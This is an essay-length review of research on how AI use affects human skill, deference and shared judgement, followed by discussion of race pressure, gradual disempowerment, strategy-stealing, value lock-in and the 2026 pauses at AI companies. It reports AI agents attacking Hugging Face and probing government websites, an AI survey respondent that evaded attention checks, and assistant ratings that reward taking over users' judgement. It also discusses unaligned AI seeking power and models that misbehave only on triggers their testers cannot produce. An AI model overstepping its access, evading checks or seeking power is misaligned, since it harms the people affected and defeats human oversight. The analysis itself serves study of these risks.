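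The long-term effects of AI use on skill are hard to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but don't record what anyone learned, while the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer, with records of 10,419 people on a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in a user's practice were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those linked to the two elite contests the researchers tracked. Because people chose for themselves whether to use AI, this difference could mean that strong programmers use it better, or that those who use it badly never reach the elite contests.

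Helpful AI can leave people less skilled, at least in the short term, when they use it to replace their own effort. A population might therefore keep its average skill in subjects people enjoy working through and lose it in subjects where they only want an answer.

### Choosing not to judge

People may keep their skills and still let an AI system decide. Such deference is often sensible, as when a patient trusts a doctor. It threatens independent judgement when people hand over questions about what is true, what is right or what to do with their lives, and stop comparing the answers with their own view.

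Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They used AI models to classify the conversations, so that nobody had to read them, and checked the ratings against human ones on a separate set. The ratings covered three risks:

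- the assistant might give the user a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion;
- the user might hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person;
- the user might hand over decisions or actions that express their values, such as the wording of a message ending a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, a severe risk of a false picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

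About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The figure was roughly 5% for society and culture and for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. People would presumably want to consult a sealed group mainly about values and how to live, which are close to the subjects where deference already seems most common.

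Users mostly asked the assistant to judge for them. On moral questions, they repeatedly asked things like "am I wrong", accepted the verdict and rarely disagreed. When deciding how to act, they asked what to say and often seem to have sent the assistant's words unchanged. Some later told the assistant they regretted a message because it hadn't sounded like them.

It is hard to tell how often the risk led to actual harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. They found no clear case in which someone had adopted a moral judgement that was not really their own. However, their method could detect this only if the user noticed and said so in the same conversation, which a person who had fully absorbed someone else's judgement would not do.

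Two further findings suggest that the problem could grow. In conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant on such ratings would reward it for taking over people's judgement. The researchers add that the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, in which case better training would only partly help.

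Deference is probably easier to reverse than lost skill, because someone who has only stopped using their own judgement can start again. But judgement also needs practice, and a person who has asked an AI assistant about every difficult decision since the age of fifteen may have no earlier habit of deciding alone to return to.

### Judgements becoming alike

People who use the same assistant may also become more alike, even if each of them thinks carefully. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get story ideas from GPT-4 and others worked alone. Readers who didn't know which stories used AI ideas rated those stories as more creative and better written, with the largest gains for the least creative writers. But those stories also resembled one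 another more, so each writer had a good reason to accept help that made the collection less varied.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, reports that seeing many AI examples made a group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. In the experiment, more than 800 people suggested new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT. Their suggestions then became examples for later participants. The results may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because the AI ideas here joined a pool of human ones, whereas many of Doshi and Hauser's writers drew on a single model for their starting point. If so, how similar people's ideas become depends partly on whether they still have other sources.

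Writing stories and listing uses for a brick are very different from judging right and wrong. The conversation records that Qiu and colleagues analysed are more relevant, but their evidence that users' concepts became less varied was mixed. The views that people converge on may also not be a fair average of the ones they started with. In *Position*, a paper on AI and democratic deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland cite research showing that language models lean towards Western values and that their summaries often underrepresent minority opinions. They still favour using AI in public debate, provided it supports people's judgement rather than replacing it, because it can translate, summarise thousands of contributions and help people put their views into words.

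### Why a thousand similar judgements can be worth ten

When many people estimate something and their errors are unrelated, most of the errors cancel out in the average. Shared errors remain however many people take part. Suppose each of n judgements has an error with variance σ² (the square of its typical size), and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average is then

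σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent judgements would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the formula that the last section used for sources, where k is now the number of independent judgements that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and r = 0.1, this gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. A million people with the same correlation would also give about 10, because k cannot exceed 1/r.

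The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, every pair of people has the same correlation, and all judgements count equally. It also leaves out any fixed bias everyone shares, such as a tendency to underestimate slow changes, which averaging would not remove.

Good advice could produce such a correlation. Suppose people estimate something on a scale from 0 to 100. Working alone, each is typically wrong by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. An assistant is also typically wrong by 10 points but gives everyone the same answer. Each person then takes a weighted average of their own estimate and the assistant's.

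| Weight given to the assistant | Typical error of one person | Correlation between people (r) | Independent judgements that 1,000 people are worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 points |
| A quarter | 7.9 points | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| Half | 7.1 points | 0.5 | 2 | 5 points |
| Three quarters | 7.9 points | 0.9 | 1.1 | 7.5 points |

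Everyone who listens to the assistant becomes more accurate. Someone who only wants to be right should give it half the weight, which cuts their typical error from 10 points to 7.1. But if everybody does this, the typical error of the group's average estimate rises from 0.3 points to 5. People can't notice this from their own results, because those have improved.

In reality the loss would usually be smaller. People already share schools, newspapers and prejudices, so r, the correlation between their judgements, was never zero. A crowd with a correlation of 0.05 was worth only about 20 independent judgements even before people used an assistant. An assistant much more accurate than any individual would also do less damage. On some questions it could be more accurate than the whole unaided crowd, and people would then do best to follow it, but it would be hard to establish that it was more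 accurate on questions of value.

People also tend to overlook shared errors. Enríquez and colleagues describe "correlation neglect", the habit of treating related sources as independent, which makes people too confident in conclusions that rest on repeated evidence. If a thousand people agree because they consulted the same assistant, their agreement will look like a strong consensus.

In the illustration, the average of 20 people who never used the assistant would typically be wrong by 2.2 points, slightly less than the average of 1,000 people who gave the assistant a quarter of the weight. Combining the two averages in proportion to their accuracy would reduce the error to 1.7 points, but adding the 20 to the crowd and counting everyone equally would leave it at about 2.5. A small independent group is therefore valuable only if others keep its judgement separate and give it far more weight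 than its share of the people, which may be difficult to defend in a democracy.

The group could also reveal a shared error, but only a fairly large one. Twenty unaided people would often differ from the crowd by a few points by chance, so a gap of less than about 4.5 points would mean little. They would probably miss the typical error of 2.5 points that arises when people give the assistant a quarter of the weight, but would have a much better chance of noticing the 7.5-point error that arises when people give it three quarters.

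This assumes that the 20 people are also independent of one another, which is unlikely if they have lived together for years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only three independent judgements, and doubling the group to 40 would add almost nothing. Dividing the 40 into five groups of eight, with no contact between groups, would make them worth about 13 if the groups' errors were unrelated. This is a reason to prefer several small groups to one large one. The forum commenter who wanted twenty groups of philosophers had a similar preference.

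### A human record that contains AI

Researchers who want to know what people think without AI can no longer assume that a person's answers are their own work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot for their trial, with 39 people from an online work platform, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with 107 people and stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching platforms and checking recordings of participants' screens. Without those checks, their comparison group would have included many AI users, and AI would have seemed to harm learning less than it did.

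Survey answers may also come from an AI rather than a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks commonly used to catch careless or automated answers. This shows that an AI can evade these checks, but not how often it happens. Researchers cannot dependably remove AI-written answers afterwards because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes, tools for detecting AI text are unreliable.

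AI may also affect people who aren't using it at the time. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined transcripts of about 280,000 academic talks and presentations on YouTube. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, speakers began to use words typical of its output, such as "delve", noticeably more often. Some may have been reading scripts AI had helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. The change suggests that the habits of AI systems can reach people through other people's speech, although a change in vocabulary doesn't show a change in judgement.

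The colonoscopy results show how losing a reference point could mislead researchers. After the Polish clinics introduced their AI tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appears to help. But the same doctors had found them in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already fallen. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain why the rate with AI was no higher than the old rate without it. A clinic that had not kept its earlier figures would have seen only an improvement and had no reason to ask whether its doctors' unaided performance had fallen.

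Records from before AI can't supply independent human judgement on new questions, such as whether an AI system should be able to inherit a house. Researchers can still collect answers from people they supervise closely for an hour, as Shen and Tamkin did. This keeps AI out of the session, but it can't remove what participants have absorbed from AI over the previous five years.

### From delegation to lost influence

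*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small decisions to rely on AI could eventually lead people to lose their influence over society as a whole, even if no AI system seeks power and no group seizes it.

One argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some power even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, move away or refuse to cooperate.

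As AI systems become better or cheaper than people, institutions replace people with them, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. An institution that depends less on people has less reason to serve them. For instance, a state that raises most of its revenue from automated companies can more easily ignore its citizens than one that relies on taxing their wages.

Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People with less economic power have less political influence, so they find it harder to pass laws that would protect their economic position. If AI systems produce much of the culture, they help shape what people want from politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end with humanity permanently unable to steer its own institutions.

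Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an earlier stage, in which people working with AI will compete against people working without it before AI systems replace people outright. If the teams of humans and AI are more efficient but their work reflects the AI's values more than the human's, important work could drift away from human values. Outsiders might not notice, because a human would still appear to be in charge.

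Writers disagree about where declining human judgement belongs in the causal sequence. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, places it in the middle. In this account, institutions delegate more to machines because people are slower. Human abilities then weaken from disuse, which makes it steadily harder for people to resist further delegation.

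The opposing view, put forward the same year, is that judgement and institutions were already in decline, and that this is why people are handing so much over to AI. Supporters can cite figures from the US National Center for Education Statistics showing that the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for AI assistants to have had much effect. They can also question whether institutions served people well to begin with. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, analysed 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

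Both accounts could be true, since people who find long documents hard to read have more reason to ask for summaries, and people who read only summaries get less practice. The literacy figures don't show whether the decline or AI use came first, or whether weaker readers delegate more of their important decisions. They measure only how well people understand written material, which is one part of judgement. If AI use causes most of the decline, people who entered a sealed group early would keep abilities that others lost. But if the decline came first, they would bring it with them, and keeping AI out would not repair it.

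The most common reply to the argument is that people have handed over many skills before and remained in control. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, and accountants no longer add up columns by hand. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has not lost power, and that losing a skill takes power away from people only when they need that skill to see the world accurately, know what they value or act on those values.

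This is a sensible test, and most uses of AI probably pass it. Programmers who forget a library's syntax can look it up. But earlier tools usually took over one narrow task, and people could still tell when the tool failed. A driver can see that satellite navigation has led to a river. Someone who asks an assistant whether to forgive a parent, or whether a war is just, has no equally clear sign if the answer is wrong, and has to check it using the same kind of judgement they have been handing over. Accountants who stopped adding up columns also still had to decide what the totals meant, which is harder, and an assistant can offer to do that as well.

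The reply is therefore most convincing where people keep the skills to check the tool. In the programming trial, error-finding skills suffered most. If that result holds over years and in other professions, people could remain formally in charge of AI systems while becoming less able to notice when to overrule them.

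## Race pressure and value lock-in

People who can still judge for themselves also need time to do so, and rivalry can take that time away. A company that expects a rival to release a powerful system in March may release its own in February, before anyone has worked out what it will do to schools or elections. Once customers depend on the product, the company can hardly withdraw it, even if releasing it was unwise.

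Even a cautious developer may hurry, because waiting alone can achieve very little. Suppose ten companies are about to release AI systems, and each release carries a separate 10% risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Another year of work would cut each risk to 2%. If all ten release now, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. If one company waits, the chance falls only to 62%, and that company loses a year of sales. If all ten wait, it falls to 18%. All ten could prefer that everyone wait and still end up releasing now. Waiting alone does more good when there are fewer rivals. With only two companies, one company's waiting would cut the risk from 19% to about 12%.

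### How competition crowds out deliberation

In a 2021 essay, Christiano described the problem as a conflict between deliberation and competition. Deliberation is how people work out, alone and together, what is true and what they want. In competition, they struggle for money, power and influence, for instance by building up industries, fighting wars or running adverts to persuade voters. Competition favours people who are good at winning, ideas that spread easily, and whichever AI system is available first, whereas people who were deliberating would hand a decision to an AI only if they trusted its judgement more than their own. Christiano expected competition to speed up over the next century as AI systems began to compete on people's behalf, and he feared that it would lead humanity to an outcome nobody wanted.

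One solution is for two rivals to agree to stop competing until they have settled what they want. They would have to halt both the fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. A pause also changes who wins by making an existing lead in AI or weapons less valuable, so whoever is ahead has a reason to refuse.

Christiano's other solution, which he called decoupling, is to let the competition continue but stop it from affecting what people conclude. Without AI, this is possible only to a limited extent. Alice and Bob can plan to do their thinking after the struggle, but by then it will have changed them. Aligned AI would make decoupling much easier. Their AI systems could earn money, fight and keep them safe, and Alice's own efforts would eventually add so little that she could spend her time thinking instead.

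Misaligned AI would make the two activities harder to separate. If the most competitive systems seek power for themselves, Alice has to build them to keep up with Bob, and then she has to compete with them too. People would have little control over how their society's values changed, because whatever goals the most capable systems happened to pursue would determine the future. Christiano thought that what humanity does with its future should not depend on which AI design makes the most money.

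One commenter doubted that even aligned AI could keep deliberation and competition apart. An AI can act for Alice only if it knows what she wants, and competition keeps producing situations she has never considered. If Bob's side began to make digital copies of its supporters and demanded votes for the copies, Alice's AI would have to ask her whether copies count as people, and she would face that hard moral question at a time of Bob's choosing. The commenter expected people in this position to be overwhelmed fairly quickly unless something limited the competition.

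Persuasion makes it harder to separate deliberation from competition because it is part of both. If Alice and Bob talk while they deliberate, they can learn from each other, but each also has a reason to mislead the other and to become smarter quickly in order to do it better. Christiano had no clean solution and did not expect the separation ever to be complete.

### The fair bargain that Alice and Bob lose

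Competition could also make a fair agreement impossible, even if it didn't change anyone's values. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with nearly everything. While neither knows who will win, both would gladly promise to treat the other well. But they talk at the slow pace that suits them, while the competition moves quickly. By the time they understand the issues well enough to agree, Alice controls 95% of the resources. Sharing equally would now reduce her share by 45 percentage points, whereas at the start it would not have reduced the share she could expect on average.

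Christiano pointed out that once they have seen the outcome, they have lost this opportunity for good. They could try to sign a precise agreement quickly, but it may be far from the one they would have reached at their own pace.

He offered a few remedies, which he admitted were strange. Alice and Bob could make a minimal agreement to isolate themselves, so that neither learns who is winning until they have settled on terms. This resembles a sealed group, except that it keeps out news about power instead of messages shaped by AI. They could also agree that the winner will later divide everything according to a careful prediction of what the two would have decided without knowing who would win. Or, if Alice won, she could simulate a world in which Bob had won, so faithfully that she could not tell whether she was the real winner or a figure in Bob's simulation, which would give her a selfish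 reason to be generous.

A winner may have no clear reason to keep such a promise. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This might work, but it would make the first compromise, including any mistakes in it, very hard to revise.

Early agreements can also be lopsided. In the discussion of Taylor's box, Dai considered two parties with equal influence who toss a coin for all of it. A party that values every extra unit of resources equally loses nothing on average, but one that mainly wants enough to live well loses a great deal, because winning everything does not make up for the risk of having nothing. If failed talks lead to a coin toss, the first party has a much stronger bargaining position. Christiano replied that something like a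 coin toss may be the default anyway, since a party that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has lost everything or can win a war outright.

### Collecting influence now and deciding later

Decoupling works only if people who are still thinking do not fall behind. Christiano hoped that their AI systems could meanwhile acquire flexible influence, meaning power and resources whose owner can decide later how to use them. Examples include money, computing power and a secure territory, but not a factory that can make only one product.

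This hope depends on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. If that is true, people who begin with nine tenths of the world's resources, and have aligned AI to look after them, should still have about nine tenths when they finish deliberating, even if they deliberate slowly.

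Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof in game theory about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy. The assumption likewise treats the struggle for the future as roughly symmetric.

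Dai doubted that people could match an unaligned AI's strategy. Such an AI plans directly for its own long-term goal with superhuman skill, while an aligned AI takes direction from people, who may not realise that some obscure technology or alliance will be decisive. Christiano answered that an aligned AI could use the same planning methods and the same facts about how to gain influence, without needing to watch and copy its rival. If its users thought that other parties were collecting more useful resources, they would want it to do the same.

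Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman AI may know that it is gaining better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to another AI that plays purely to win. In chess, the player loses only pride by doing this. In politics or business, people also care how their side wins, and an AI that they could stop or correct at every step might be too slow to compete. Dai saw this as a basic tension between keeping AI under human control and keeping up with AI that nobody controls.

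The assumption has other weak points. People want to stay alive, sane and in touch with the world, while an AI without such needs can take greater risks. Small groups can leave disaster prevention to large ones. Groups that want everyone to have less can simply destroy things. Christiano worried that people who did not understand or care about the long-term future would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He still concluded that the assumption is mostly true, though his list of possible failures persuaded one reviewer that it is mostly false.

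This disagreement matters to a sealed group because, if the group spends decades thinking, someone outside must still have enough influence at the end to act on its answer.

### Whether solving alignment buys enough time

Aligned AI might also give people only a short respite before the next emergency. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, accepted that solving alignment merely postpones the need for global coordination, but still thought that it would do a great deal of good. In the exchange about Taylor's box, he used a small model to estimate how much good would remain if further dangers followed. It has two probabilities:

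- P1 is the probability that the world learns to coordinate before anyone builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment.
- P2 is the probability that it does so before the next hurdle after that, which might be a destructive technology or a philosophical problem that people must solve in time.

P2 cannot be smaller than P1, because it includes the cases in which the world coordinates early. In those cases the world can hold dangerous AI back, so nobody needs to have solved alignment beforehand. Solving alignment therefore helps only in the other cases. If there is no later hurdle, it saves a share of humanity's potential future equal to 1 − P1. If there is one, solving alignment helps only when the world learns to coordinate between the two hurdles, so the share is P2 − P1.

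| P1 | P2 | Value of solving alignment with no later hurdle | Value with a later hurdle | Share of the value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | seven eighths |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | half |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | one eighth |

The last column equals (P2 − P1) / (1 − P1), the chance that a world that failed to coordinate before dangerous AI arrived will coordinate before the next hurdle. Christiano thought this chance was at least a half, so later hurdles could reduce the value of solving alignment by at most half.

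Dai thought a half was much too high. He read Christiano's earlier argument as showing only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helps them build destructive technology, and he didn't see how a half followed from that. His objection seems right, because even if AI helps with both equally, we can't infer much about which will come first.

He also argued that an unaligned AI has good reason to join a pact against a weapon that would destroy everyone, itself included, but would not join a pact to wait while people settle philosophical questions, such as how two AI systems can safely merge or how one can improve itself without losing its values. Aligned systems would have to wait for people to decide, while unaligned systems would move ahead among themselves as fast as they could.

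In a variation on one of Dai's examples, three AI systems each hold a third of the world's resources, and any two could join forces to destroy the other. A system whose users need five years to approve the terms of an alliance is likely to be left out. If many later hurdles are like this, P2 may be only slightly higher than P1, as in the last row of the table.

Another participant questioned whether unaligned systems would be faster. These systems' goals might be as complicated as human ones and take as long to work out, and some unaligned systems would lose to others. A reader of Christiano's original post doubted the argument's claim that a well-coordinated world could do without alignment. Arrangements that restrain agents of human ability might fail against something far more capable. If so, solving alignment would be valuable even in the cases the model leaves out.

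### Racing and pausing in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warn that automated AI research could make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing progress across the industry. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

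One example of race pressure is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Companies began to slow down anyway in the summer. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described the most advanced development that month as more or less paused, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. In September, the Associated Press reported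 that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models, and linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

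UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

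Amodei also argued that voluntary restraint was not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes his proposal for a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the period, and safety work would be partly exempt.

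OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a different plan. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. This is a serious problem for any agreement, because a company that cannot check its rivals' progress has to trust them to hold back. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

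These pauses show that race pressure does not force companies to train at full speed whatever the risk. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after first selling shares to the public, and its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Investors do not seem to have punished the company, although a broker's favourable rating and the company's entry into a major share index on the same day may also explain the rise.

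But a company may have other reasons to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that a slowdown suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* discusses whether the companies are being careful or making a strategic retreat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down, and his company would sell less if laboratories trained fewer models. These motives matter because a company that pauses to save money will probably start again when money is cheaper, even if its systems are no safer.

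Antitrust law can also keep a race going, because a court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

The pauses have also been short. In an earlier debate, Christiano predicted that concern about AI would delay it by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. His opponent thought companies would invest less in alignment than Christiano expected, and doubted that they could turn extra time and money into useful research. A six-week pause is much shorter than the shortest delay Christiano predicted, though several companies' pauses may add up.

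A 90-day wait would give people time to test a model, but hardly time to decide what they want from it. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years, and that political institutions move far more slowly. Christiano imagined human deliberation lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but later said that this might be unrealistic. He put the direct loss from delay at about a billionth of the future's value per year. If that is roughly right, humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting, and only the rivalry between its members makes waiting harmful to them.

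### How a choice could become permanent

A hasty decision does less harm if people can reverse it later. In the past they usually could, because rulers died, neighbours invaded, subjects rebelled and new technology upset old habits. The Nazis, for example, proclaimed a "Thousand-Year Reich" that fell after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove these sources of change. Someone could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

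Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values, but afterwards they are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set. By this definition, a society that is still free to change its values is locked in if it almost certainly won't. They acknowledge as a drawback that the definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of people who have thought for a very long time and are still open to argument.

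Their argument has three steps, and the first is preserving a goal exactly. Written rules don't cover questions their writers never considered, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they had never heard of. A stored mind could answer such questions, either as a digital copy of a human brain or as an AI that had spent years learning what the founders meant. Computers can also preserve such a mind almost without error by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion.

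This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart and quickly replace any that were lost. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid. But it depends on somebody being able to build suitable minds, and it preserves whatever the founders put in, including their mistakes.

The second step is an institution that continues to act on the goal. Human officials have their own aims, and each generation replaces the last. AGI systems could do all the work instead if people had solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough. The systems would only need human-level ability and values close to the founders', and they could be slow and expensive if the institution was powerful enough to ban better competitors.

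The institution would also have to prevent its systems from changing as they learned. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the relevant information in a different order, and compare their answers. It could reset the systems that did routine work at frequent intervals, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more.

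Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. Human values seem hard to separate from knowledge and habit, and if the same is true of AGI, learning might shift its values. A goal can also change when the meaning of its terms changes, as "protect democracy" would if people disagreed about who counts as a voter. Testing could also miss a system that misbehaves only when it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspecting the system's internal workings might reveal this, but the researcher Lee Sharkey has given reasons to think that very capable AI could be impossible to interpret.

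The third step, protection from outside disruption, assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would be a small threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster permanently destroys civilisation, and AI systems would not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun. Human opponents would also be manageable, because the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch every person. Renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

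They rate this step as solid too, though they are unsure about cyberattacks on such a centralised system and make an exception for alien civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson has described a different future, in which space colonies vary and compete, and selection keeps changing them. The assumption of dominance may be the most doubtful part. Several evenly matched rivals could keep one another from locking anything in, as long as none of them won and they did not agree to lock something in together.

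Race pressure could make people want stability. If AGI greatly speeds up technology and politics, people might live through a century's worth of wars and upheavals in a few years. Leaders who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives would have to make society much more stable than it is now. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, they could extend the arrangement from decades to centuries with little extra effort, without anyone having to decide that it should last forever.

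Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. A wise society might reduce the risk until it was negligible, but they point out that a society that made such states permanently unlikely would already have stabilised itself to some extent, because one feature of its future would be predictable.

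### Freezing values as a defence

Some people might choose lock-in to protect themselves. Someone who keeps hearing superhumanly persuasive arguments and cannot tell which are honest could instruct her AI to serve the values she holds today and ignore any later change of mind. If she also told it to ignore later attempts to cancel that instruction, she would be safe from manipulation but could never correct a mistake in those values. Filters on her conversations would still let some new ideas through, but under this instruction no new idea could change what her AI does.

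She would have less reason to do this if she could tell drift from progress. Finnveden and colleagues list three signs that an AI's values have drifted, and these can be applied to people as well:

- The new view plainly contradicts values that the earlier version stated clearly.
- The earlier version, given a fair summary of the new view, is sure that it breaks a rule they never wanted to break.
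- The new view depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

A man who has always eaten meat might visit a slaughterhouse and become convinced that killing animals for food is wrong. His new view contradicts what he used to say, and his earlier self might well have rejected it. He might also have kept his old view if he had first read a good defence of farming. All three signs are present, but he may simply have learned something. A patient manipulator could lead him to a false conclusion through many small steps, each of which his earlier self would have accepted, perhaps without producing any of these signs.

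If an argument made its systems disagree, an institution that was very afraid of drift could refuse to consider it, choose a safe second-best option, and train simple AI systems to recognise and block the argument in future. Finnveden and colleagues note that the institution could even stop doing philosophy altogether. Its values might then remain stable even though they would not withstand scrutiny. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this. They also think it possible that all institutions that kept doing philosophy would eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only those that stopped could lock in very different values.

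Refusing to change can still be a sensible choice. Let q be the share of a person's future changes of mind that manipulation would cause, h the harm from each of these, and g the gain from each honest one. Refusing every change is better when

q × h > (1 − q) × g

If manipulation does as much harm as honest change does good, it makes sense to refuse change when more than half of it would come from manipulation. If manipulation does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to a fifth. In a very hostile environment, a careful person could reasonably conclude that she had passed it.

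That conclusion supports a freeze only while the environment remains hostile. A permanent freeze would also prevent her from learning after the interval, when trustworthy AI could make q very small. A temporary freeze is therefore much easier to justify, but somebody has to end it. She would use her frozen values and beliefs to judge whether it was safe to stop, and if these included a deep distrust of outsiders, she might never agree. She could choose an end date in advance, but it might come too early.

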